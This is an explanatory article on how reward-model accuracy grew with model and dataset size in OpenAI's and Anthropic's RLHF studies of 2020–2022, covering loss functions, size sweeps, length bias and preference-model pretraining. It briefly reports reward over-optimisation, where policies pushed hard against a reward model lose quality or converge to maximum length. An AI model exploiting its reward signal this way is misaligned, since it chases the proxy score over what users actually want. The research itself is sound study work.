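# How reward model accuracy grew with model size in the RLHF studies of 2020–2022

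## What a reward model is and what accuracy per doubling measures

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to improve the policy, the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, and Anthropic applied it to a general chat assistant in 2022. Both companies also trained reward models of several sizes on the same human judgements to see how much better the larger ones did.

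In an appendix to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) raise the practical question behind those experiments: "should we invest in collecting a larger dataset, or in training larger models?" Collecting human judgements involves paying people and takes weeks to organise. Adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, requires more computing time, both in training and whenever the reward model scores a response. Comparing the two investments requires a measure that responds to both, and the early papers used accuracy at predicting human choices.

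### From human choices to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each recording one person's judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), paid labelers picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The summaries came from several sources, including the current policy, its starting version and the poster's own summary. Anthropic's crowdworkers instead held open-ended conversations with a model. At every turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of two responses.

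Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally. This probably raises measured accuracy a little, since close calls are the hardest to predict, and is one reason to compare different companies' accuracy figures carefully.

The reward model begins as an ordinary language model. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers at each token, which a final matrix converts into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that matrix with a scalar head, a list of weights whose inner product with the vector is a single number, the score. Training adjusts the rest of the network as well as the head. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned to write summaries and gave the head random initial weights. In *A General Language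 Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took the score from the last token of the text and found that appending a special end-of-context token sometimes helped. The design is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias put scalar heads on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

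No labeler ever supplies a score, so the training has to work from choices alone. It does so by assuming that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a human choice, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r_good is the score of the response that the person chose and r_bad the score of the other, the pairwise logistic loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_good − r_bad) = ln(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

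OpenAI printed the left-hand form and Anthropic the right-hand one, and the two are the same function.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.3 and response B a score of 1.3. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss on this pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeler chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the labeler chose B. The training step then raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.27 if the labeler chose A and 0.73 if the labeler chose B. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 5 has almost no effect on training.

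The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. The zero point is therefore a convention (OpenAI set it so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero), and raw scores from two reward models cannot be compared.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's parameters. Bai and colleagues used this method, mostly with n = 16, to produce some of the responses their crowdworkers compared.

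Reinforcement learning does change the policy. It writes a response, receives the score as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability under the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This matters because a reward model only approximates human preferences. When OpenAI's team optimised lightly against an early reward model, labelers liked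 the summaries better. With further optimisation, quality fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

How much one can gain by optimizing against a reward model depends partly on the number of comparisons used to train it. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the improvement in true reward that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Results from experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges closely fit the same curve.

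### What validation accuracy counts

Developers set some comparisons aside before training. Validation accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human preferred. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a success, so guessing scores 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is well below 100%, because people who judge the same pair often disagree.

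Accuracy is easy to compute and understand, but it ignores the size of the gap between scores. A correct ranking with a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 5. This hardly matters for best-of-n, which picks a response using only the order of the scores, but it can matter a lot for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when the scores of a policy's likely responses are close together, the policy improves slowly however accurate the ranking. To test this, they treated a strong reward model as the ground truth and built a copy that ranked every response the same way, making it 100% accurate, but gave scores that were closer together. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this copy than with ordinary reward models that correctly ranked only about 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own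 responses.

Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the accuracy, but for a score gap of 1, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 73% to more than 99.9%. Bai and colleagues checked calibration separately by plotting accuracy against the score gap. Their models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the theoretical curve very well, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

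Validation accuracy doesn't measure how well a reward model judges responses unlike those in its training data, which is the most serious omission for anyone using it as a forecast. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test case in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other answer is fluent and cites a government website but gets details wrong. The preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) strongly favoured the wrong answer. This may be because they had trained only on text written by language models, whereas people wrote both of these answers.

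A change of test set can reverse which of two reward models is more accurate. In the experiments with the squeezed scores, one ordinary reward model was trained only on pairs from the policy it would later score, and another only on pairs from a public dataset. The first was more accurate than the second on the policy's own responses (66.0% against 58.7%) but less accurate on the public dataset (63.0% against 76.2%). The early size experiments measured accuracy on comparisons held out from the same collection as the training data, where a reward model should be most accurate.

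Ranking errors also differ in how much they harm training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes has almost no effect on training, and that an undeserved low score for a mediocre response can help by keeping the policy from settling on that response. In their experiments, accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm usually tracked the final policy's performance better than unweighted accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

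A gain in validation accuracy is decent evidence of better best-of-n selection but much weaker evidence of a better policy after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted best-of-n performance across 113 reward models. For reinforcement learning, performance also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested reward models that write a verdict instead of returning a score. Those that reasoned before judging were more accurate at every size, but those that answered directly trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger model.

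### Varying size and little else

Measuring how the number of parameters affects accuracy requires changing that number and holding everything else fixed. A size sweep is the closest anyone has come to this. Researchers take a family of language models that share a design and training history, train each as a reward model on the same comparisons with the same recipe, and plot accuracy against size.

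Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one below. They trained all seven on 400 billion tokens of the same text mixture, with the same vocabulary and maximum input length. The width of each network was always 128 times its number of layers. Pretraining compute still rose with size, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for every token. The curves therefore show the combined effect of a larger model and the extra compute used to pretrain it.

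Anthropic's parameter counts exclude the embedding table, which stores one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. The table would add about 1% to the 52-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, whose width works out at 512, the table holds some 34 million parameters, more than twice the model's stated size. Comparing these curves directly with those of a model family that counts embeddings therefore misplaces the smallest model by nearly two doublings.

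The effect of size cannot be isolated by fitting a line through unrelated models of various sizes, although that would be much cheaper. Other differences between the models also affect accuracy and could be mistaken for an effect of size. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Among models of similar size, the best beat the popular Llama-3 choice by as much as 14%. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model gave a benchmark score of 72.9, while starting from a version of that model with additional instruction training gave 84.2, a difference of more than 11 points with no change in parameter count. Even within a single family, size may not be the only difference. Raychev and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters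 and caution that their design does not separate size from every other difference between the models.

### Reading a gain per doubling

In the early sweeps accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model or the dataset grew by a constant factor. This is a log-linear trend, and a convenient way to write it is

accuracy = a + b · log₂(parameters) + c · log₂(comparisons).

Doubling a number adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm, so b is the accuracy gained by doubling the parameters with the comparisons held fixed, and c is the accuracy gained by doubling the comparisons with the parameters held fixed. If each model is four times the size of the one before, each step covers two doublings, and a rise of 3 points per step means 1.5 points per doubling. Anthropic's models range from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, which is about twelve doublings.

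Papers do not always use base 2. Since ln(P) = 0.693 · log₂(P) and log₁₀(P) = 0.301 · log₂(P), the conversion is one multiplication:

| Logarithm in the formula | Multiply the coefficient by | A coefficient of 0.02 means, per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| base 2 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| natural (base e) | 0.693 | 1.4 points |
| base 10 | 0.301 | 0.6 points |

Mistaking a natural logarithm for a base-10 one shrinks the calculated gain by a factor of 2.3. Bai and colleagues write only "log" in their fitted formula, but elsewhere in their appendix they give log(64) as about 4.2, which shows that they mean the natural logarithm. Some formulas also divide the parameter count by a reference size before taking the logarithm, which changes a but not b.

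The straight line describes only the measured range. It must flatten eventually because human disagreement limits accuracy. The formula also has no term that combines parameters with comparisons, so it implies that a larger model helps as much with 8,000 comparisons as with 64,000.

A gain in accuracy given as a percentage can mean percentage points or relative growth. A rise from 50% to 55% is 5 percentage points, but a relative increase of 10%. Ahrabian and colleagues report relative figures, so they list a rise from 53.7 to 68.2 on one part of their benchmark, which is 14.5 points, as 27.0%. The 14% advantage over Llama-3 is also relative. The difference between the two measures grows over several doublings. Starting from 65%, six doublings at "2%" each lead to 77% if the gains are in percentage points, and to about 73% if they are relative. The coefficients b and c are in percentage points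 when accuracy is written as a percentage.

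## OpenAI's sweeps on summaries (2020) and web-assisted answers (2021)

OpenAI estimated both coefficients of this formula in 2020, using short summaries of Reddit posts, and again in 2021, using long answers that a model had researched on the web. Doubling the parameters raised accuracy more than doubling the comparisons did in the first study, but in the second, doubling the comparisons had a much larger effect.

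### The Reddit comparisons

The posts came from TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read"), a public dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts, each summarized by its author. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with original summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The reward models in this study therefore judged very short summaries on a narrow range of subjects.

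OpenAI reported that it used about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. The contractors first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. They then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The training loss used only which summary they preferred and ignored how confident they were.

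The researchers chose to collect more labels rather than more reliable ones. They usually had one labeler judge each pair, although the majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Low-confidence judgements improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement.

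The team collected comparisons in stages, each time training a reward model on everything gathered so far, using it to produce new summaries, and sending those out to be judged. The first reward model had about 10,800 comparisons and the second about 41,900. The final set had 64,832. Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose "what seemed best at the time". Their breakdown of the final set implies that slightly more than half of the pairs contain only human-written summaries and samples from two early summarizers, with 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Fewer than 8% include a summary by a 6.7-billion-parameter model. About one in eight pairs compare two summaries from the same heavily optimised 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Such pairs are among the hardest to judge, and even the researchers agreed with one another on only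 about 65% of the most difficult ones.

### Seven sizes and four amounts of data

OpenAI trained seven GPT-3-style reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. It pretrained them on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia, then trained each to write TL;DR summaries before adding a scalar head and training it on comparisons. The larger reward models therefore started out as better summarizers, and the measured effect of size includes that advantage. The ratio of width to number of layers also varied a little, from about 80 to 85 in the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters to 128 in those with 6.7 and 13 billion.

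Stiennon and colleagues plotted accuracy against model size, with separate curves for training sets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Their standard recipe made one pass through the data in batches of 64, which takes 125 steps for 8,000 comparisons and 1,000 steps for 64,000. Doubling the comparisons therefore also doubles the number of training steps, so the gain from more data combines the effects of both.

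Larger models need smaller parameter adjustments during training, so the team searched for a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately for each reward model, trying at least seven values. The 6.7-billion-parameter model used one third of the rate used for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also repeated training with between three and ten random seeds, because the order of the comparisons and the initial weights of the head both affected the result, and kept the run that did best on a development set. This set contained only labels that they expected to match their own judgement about 80% of the time. Picking the best of ten runs inflates a model's score more than picking the best of three, and the team did not report how many seeds each size received.

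Across the sweep, doubling the parameters raised validation accuracy by about 1.8% and doubling the comparisons raised it by about 1.1%. If these are percentage points, the formula becomes

accuracy = a + 1.8 · log₂(parameters) + 1.1 · log₂(comparisons).

The largest model has 81 times as many parameters as the smallest, or about 6.3 doublings, so size accounts for a rise of about 11 points. The data range covers three doublings, which add 3.3 points. Much of the difference comes from the wider range of sizes, since three doublings of parameters would add 5.4 points.

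The plot also has two lines for human performance, one for a single person and a higher one for a group vote. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was beginning to approach the single-person line. Labelers agreed on 72% of the training pairs, which gives a rough idea of where that line lies. With that estimate, the formula implies that the smallest model, trained on the least data, scored somewhere just under 60%.

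### Percentage points or relative growth

Stiennon and colleagues report both gains as percentages without saying whether they mean percentage points or relative increases. If the smallest model is 60% accurate, the two readings differ by about 4 percentage points at the largest size.

The paper's appendix suggests that the reported gain of 1.8% per doubling of model size is in percentage points, not relative terms. It lists how often the final 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter reward models agreed with labelers on three further sets of Reddit summaries. On average, the smaller model agreed 63.6% of the time and the larger one 67.6%. The two sizes are 2.4 doublings apart (log₂(6.7/1.3) = 2.37), so agreement rose by 1.7 points per doubling, or 2.6% in relative terms. The 1.7 is much closer to the reported 1.8. This is a coarse test because the individual agreement rates have standard errors of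 one to two points, but differences on an accuracy plot are also usually read in percentage points. The calculations below treat the gains as points.

### The same two sizes on other tests

The researchers also ran several other tests on the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter models, and each test gives a separate estimate of the gain per doubling. In one, the models judged summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, although they had trained only on Reddit comparisons. In another, labelers made small improvements to existing summaries, and the researchers counted how often a reward model preferred the improved version. The researchers also swapped people's roles in correct summaries so that, for instance, the person who ended a relationship became the one who was left.

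Several of these results differ between the paper's main text and its appendix. The table includes both versions, along with the three sets of Reddit pairs from the previous check.

| Test | 1.3B | 6.7B | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, main text | 62.4% | 66.5% | 1.7 |
| News summaries, appendix | 64.8% | 66.5% | 0.7 |
| Improving edits, main text | 79.4% | 82.8% | 1.4 |
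| Improving edits, appendix | 81.2% | 83.7% | 1.1 |
| Role reversals, main text | 92.9% | 97.2% | 1.8 |
| Role reversals, appendix | 93.1% | 97.4% | 1.8 |
| Reddit pairs from the 1.3B summarizer | 65.8% | 70.8% | 2.1 |
| Reddit pairs from the 6.7B summarizer | 67.5% | 69.7% | 0.9 |
| Reddit pairs from the 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.3% | 2.1 |

The appendix considerably weakens the main text's apparent support for the sweep, which consists of gains of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.8 points per doubling. The main text's 62.4% for the smaller model on news summaries is probably a copying error. In the appendix, that figure is how often labelers chose the longer of two news summaries, and it appears in the same row as the reward models' results. The appendix gives the smaller model 64.8%, which reduces the gain on news to 0.7 points per doubling, well under half the headline rate.

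The match on role reversals means almost nothing, because both models score near 100% and have little room to improve. The error rate is more informative, and it falls from about 7% for the smaller model to about 3% for the larger one. Role reversal is one of ten artificial tests in the appendix, each of which pairs a summary with one that the researchers intended to be worse. The larger model did better on six of them and worse on four, and some of the differences were large. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't usually ask for advice. The smaller model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, and the larger one 74.5%. But when the choice was between a post's title and the same title written twice, the smaller model chose the single title 84.6% of the time and the larger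 one only 58.4%.

The Reddit pairs are the best evidence in the table. Like the news test, they use real summaries and ordinary human judgements, but they also match the subject matter of the sweep, and the paper gives no conflicting figures for them. In each set, a single model wrote both summaries with the same sampling settings, so a reward model could not score well just by recognising which system was better. The gains of 2.1, 0.9 and 2.1 points fall on both sides of the sweep's 1.8. They suggest that larger reward models were more accurate, by roughly one to two points per doubling, but they can't confirm the 1.8 to a tenth of a point. They are also not independent evidence, because they come from the same project and training data, with one selected model at each size.

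The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model could predict one labeler's choice about as well as another labeler could. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer, the model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time, and two labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. On news, the figures were 66.5% and 66.9%. Groups of at least three labelers did better than the model on all four sets, by between 3 and 8 points, although some of the standard errors were large.

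### The preference for length

The edited summaries showed a bias toward longer summaries, which the larger model mostly kept. When an improving edit made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edit 89.2% of the time, about as often as humans (88.6%). When an improving edit made it shorter, the model preferred it only 66.0% of the time, against 76.2% for humans. These figures come from the appendix; the main text gives a slightly wider gap for shortening edits, 62.6% against 76.4%.

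The smaller model preferred the shortening edits 63.6% of the time, nearly 13 points less often than people did. A model with five times as many parameters narrowed that gap by only 2.4 points, or about 1 point per doubling. If that rate held, the reward model would need another ten doublings, to some 7 trillion parameters, to accept shortening edits as often as people did. Overall accuracy can rise by 4 or 5 points while a specific fault like this one hardly changes.

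Labelers preferred longer summaries, so some of the reward model's bias towards length correctly reflects their preferences. Length alone is therefore a useful predictor of their choices. Always choosing the longer of two news summaries matches labelers 62.4% of the time, only 4 points less than the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. On the Reddit pairs, the same rule scores between 54% and 57%, and the reward model's lead is larger, though still under 7 points on pairs from the policy after reinforcement learning.

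The bias carried over into the policies. OpenAI reported that its models "converged to the longest allowable length". People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the originals about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. The uncorrected figure for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 61%. The team always used a reward model of the same size as the policy, so the 9-point difference between the uncorrected figures can't be attributed to the larger reward model.

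### Reproduction on open models

The dataset is public, and other groups have since trained their own reward models on it, including Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeats OpenAI's procedure most closely. It uses a different model family, the open Pythia models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Validation accuracy again rose with size, over a narrower range of about 2.8 doublings. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate at every size, so the increase does not depend on tuning each size separately, and they ran four random seeds.

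Huang and colleagues also found that the training portion of the released data contains 92,858 pairs, many more than the 64,832 in the original paper, so the repetition is not exact. The validation portion is much more varied, with 241 different pairings of the systems that wrote the two summaries, compared with 47 in the training portion. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on the validation pairs to this difference. Accuracy on those pairs therefore partly measures how well a reward model handles kinds of summaries it hasn't trained on. A new sweep of model sizes using this validation portion should give lower scores than one using a random split of the training pairs.

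### WebGPT's reward models

OpenAI's second sweep appeared in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only web browser. It searches Bing, opens pages and saves quotations from them, then writes an answer of about a paragraph that cites them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The reward model takes the question, the answer and the quotations, and returns one score.

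Comparing two such answers took about ten minutes, far longer than comparing summaries. Labelers rated how trustworthy the sources were and marked which claims had support, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A claim counted as supported if a reliable quotation backed it or if it was common knowledge, and labelers did not have to check facts independently. The team collected 21,548 comparisons, or about 3,600 hours of work. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the project's demonstrations and comparisons.

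Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the overall verdict, treating "better" and "much better" as the same. They also tried having the model predict some of the other ratings as an additional task, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

The middle of the scale, "equally good", did play a part. The team treated a tie as a soft label, meaning that each answer counts as the winner with a weight of one half. If d is the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

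loss = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d).

This loss is smallest when d is 0, at about 0.69, and rises to about 0.81 when the gap is 1, whichever answer has the higher score. Ties therefore train the reward model to give two answers similar scores. A dataset without ties can do this only indirectly, when labelers disagree about which answer is better. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, close to the 72% in the summary study, if we count it as half an agreement when one labeler chose a tie and the other had a clear preference.

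The researchers had collected many of the comparisons to tune and evaluate policies, and did not want to waste them. The answers came from models that varied in size and training method, but most came from models with 175 billion parameters. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and used the other 5,500 only for evaluation.

The team trained reward models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, steps of about 4.1 and 3.8 doublings. Each started from a model of the same size that had already learned to use the browser by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Training settings also differed between sizes, so this was not a strict size sweep. The starting models had made two, five and three passes through the demonstrations, from smallest to largest. The largest reward model used batches half the size of the others' and a different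 learning-rate setting. The team also put less effort into tuning the two smaller sizes, which should, if anything, make size look more valuable than it is.

Size nevertheless made little difference to accuracy. Doubling the comparisons raised it by about 1.8%, while doubling the parameters raised it by roughly 0.4%, a trend Nakano and colleagues call "noisier". As in the summary study, these are presumably percentage points. At that rate, the 230-fold increase from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, or about 7.8 doublings, added about 3 points.

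Chance could account for some of that figure but probably not all of it. If the accuracies were measured on all 5,500 evaluation comparisons, the standard error for each model is at most 0.7 points. The slope implies a gain of only about 1.5 points from one size to the next, so an error of 0.7 points in the middle model's accuracy could easily make the line look bent. Three sizes are also too few to show much about the shape of a curve.

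Doubling the data also helped more than doubling the parameters when the researchers scaled the policies instead of the reward models, but the margin was narrower. To avoid the cost of human evaluations, they scored the policies with a 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on separate data. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised a policy's score by about 0.13, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.09. Under the σ function, these gains correspond to people preferring the improved policy's answers an expected 53% and 52% of the time, approximately.

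### Opposite rankings

| | Reddit summaries (2020) | WebGPT answers (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model sizes | seven, 160M to 13B | three, 760M to 175B |
| Training comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | up to about 16,000 |
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Gain per doubling of comparisons | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Gain over the full range of sizes | 11 points | 3 points |

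Both studies report a gain of 1.8, but in the first it came from doubling the parameters and in the second from doubling the comparisons, so the figure is easy to misquote.

Increasing reward model size from 760 million to 13 billion parameters, a range both studies cover, would add about 7.4 points of accuracy at the rate in the summary study and about 1.6 points at the WebGPT rate. The gains from data are closer together, at 1.1 and 1.8 points for each doubling, so most of the disagreement is about the value of size. The summary results favor spending on a larger reward model, while the WebGPT results favor spending on more labelers. The studies also differed in their tasks, the models that wrote the responses and the care taken in tuning, and any of these might have contributed to the disagreement.

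## Anthropic's sweeps on summaries and on assistant dialogue (2021–2022)

Anthropic used a single family of models for its sweeps. In 2021 it trained preference models on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, and in 2022 on those summaries again and on conversations between crowdworkers and an assistant. In conversations where the workers wanted help, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy about twice as much as doubling the number of parameters. More data had also helped more than more parameters in WebGPT. On the summaries, accuracy rose with model size, but too unevenly for Anthropic to offer a formula.

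### Seven models of one shape

Askell and colleagues used a fixed ratio of width to layers, which earlier research had found to be roughly optimal. A model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding the embedding table, so at a fixed ratio the total grows with the cube of the number of layers.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Doublings from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 13M | – |
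| 6 | 768 | 42M | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 197M | 2.2 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 810M | 2.0 |
| 24 | 3,072 | 2.7B | 1.8 |
| 40 | 5,120 | 13B | 2.2 |
| 64 | 8,192 | 52B | 2.0 |

The 64-layer model has 16³, or 4,096, times as many parameters as the 4-layer model, which is exactly twelve doublings. Each step between models is only roughly fourfold, so a steady gain of 1 point per doubling would raise accuracy by 1.8 to 2.2 points from one model to the next.

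Askell and colleagues set the learning rate for the final training on comparisons at one hundredth of each model's pretraining rate, whereas OpenAI had searched for a rate at each model size. They also skipped OpenAI's preliminary stage of training each model to write summaries.

### Ranking compared with imitation

The 2021 paper asks when it is worth training a preference model at all. A simpler alternative is imitation learning, which takes the better response from each pair and trains an ordinary language model to write it. Such a model can also rank responses, because it assigns a probability to any text. Askell and colleagues averaged the log-probability over a response's tokens and counted the response with the higher average as the model's choice. (Adding up the log-probabilities instead would penalise long responses.)

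Anthropic's researchers compared the two methods on nine datasets. They classed three as ranked, meaning the responses lie on a scale of quality: the Reddit summaries, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an event (HellaSwag), and pairs of scenarios to order by how pleasant they are. They classed the other six as binary, meaning the answers are either right or wrong. These included Python functions that pass or fail their tests, the missing last word of a passage, and four sets of moral judgements.

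On the ranked tasks, preference models were much more accurate than models trained by imitation, and the gap tended to grow with model size. On the binary tasks, the two kinds of model differed little.

Askell and colleagues attribute the gain on ranked tasks to the quality of the examples an imitator must copy. The better of two summaries may still be poor. An imitator can train on only the very best examples, which leaves it with little data, or on all the preferred summaries, which teaches it to write mediocre ones. A preference model learns only which of two summaries is better, so it can learn even from a pair of bad ones. The problem does not arise with binary tasks, because every correct answer is worth copying.

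The imitators also had an unusually good start on two of the binary tasks, because the models had already trained on a great deal of Python and because predicting the last word of a passage is almost the same as pretraining. Askell and colleagues point to a study of mathematics problems in which a model that judged solutions benefited more from additional data than an imitator did. That study had only thousands of training problems, while Askell and colleagues used millions of Python files.

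The division into ranked and binary tasks is partly a matter of judgement. HellaSwag marks one continuation as correct, so it could easily count as binary. Preference modeling did far better on it, so the pattern would no longer hold if it were reclassified. The result for summaries, which is the one that matters for choosing a reward model, doesn't depend on the classification.

The Python experiment also tested best-of-n selection. The researchers generated 100 attempts at each function and checked how often the top-scoring attempt among k was correct. For some models, it was correct less often as k grew, because a larger set of attempts is more likely to include a wrong one with a very high score.

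### The summarization result

For the summaries, Askell and colleagues shuffled OpenAI's public data, trained on 64,000 pairs and tested on 29,000. The total of about 93,000 matches the size of the public release's training portion, so the test pairs were probably a random sample of that portion. They would then lack the unfamiliar pairings of summarizers that make OpenAI's validation portion harder. Some posts will also have appeared in both training and testing, unless the researchers kept all the pairs about each post together, which they do not mention doing. For both reasons, Anthropic's accuracies on summaries are probably higher than they would have been on OpenAI's validation pairs.

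However, the test set has 29,000 pairs, so the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is only about 0.3 points. Chance in the choice of test pairs therefore can't explain much unevenness in accuracy between model sizes.

Larger models had a lower test loss on every dataset. The loss sometimes closely followed a power law, falling by a constant proportion each time the number of parameters grew by a constant factor, but often it did not. On some datasets it began to fall faster somewhere in the hundreds of millions of parameters. All but the smallest model were well calibrated on the summaries.

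Askell and colleagues combined preference models that had been trained first on different public datasets and then on the same summaries. This raised accuracy by only about 0.5%, even though combining two models roughly doubles the compute needed to score a response.

### Preference model pretraining

Anthropic used those public datasets in an extra training stage between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. Askell and colleagues called this stage preference model pretraining, or PMP. They trained the preference model on millions of judgements that people had already made for other reasons, so that it would need fewer paid comparisons.

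The largest source was Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, which supplied 5.8 million pairs. The researchers gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. For example, an accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 4, and an answer with one upvote that nobody accepted scores 1. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question that have different scores. Reddit comments with different numbers of votes supplied another 1.1 million pairs. Wikipedia supplied a further 1.4 million, in which the better text was the version of a section that an editor had restored after suspected vandalism.

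Turning each pair into two separate judgements worked better than training directly on these rankings. If answer A beat answer B, the model was trained to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and the reverse for B. After training on 500 pairs from the final task, models pretrained this way were on average 5% more accurate than those pretrained on the rankings, and after 5,000 pairs, 2% more accurate.

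Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on one detailed ranking must partly unlearn it to learn a different one. They tested this with 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. They pretrained models on versions of the order scrambled to different degrees, then trained them on the original. The more scrambled the pretraining order, the more slowly the models learned the original, and beyond a certain point they did worse than with no pretraining. A model pretrained only to separate the top half of the symbols from the bottom half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order.

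PMP also needed a second loss term, which trained the model to predict the text of the better response. Without this term, PMP helped when there were few comparisons in the final training stage, but with more of them the model was less accurate than one that had skipped PMP. The researchers guessed that training on comparisons alone teaches the model shortcuts, such as attending to length, that don't carry over to other tasks.

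With 500 training pairs from the final task, preference model pre-training (PMP) considerably improved models with more than about 1 billion parameters and did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. These results are averages over the summaries, HellaSwag and five sets of ethical judgements, so they are only a rough guide to how much PMP helps on human comparisons of responses.

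In a size sweep, PMP therefore makes the gain per doubling of parameters look bigger when comparisons are scarce, because it raises the accuracy of large models but not small ones. It also starts large models at a higher accuracy, so additional comparisons improve them less. OpenAI's reward models had no PMP stage. In the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues put every preference model through PMP, so their figures for how accuracy changes with parameters and with comparisons include its effects.

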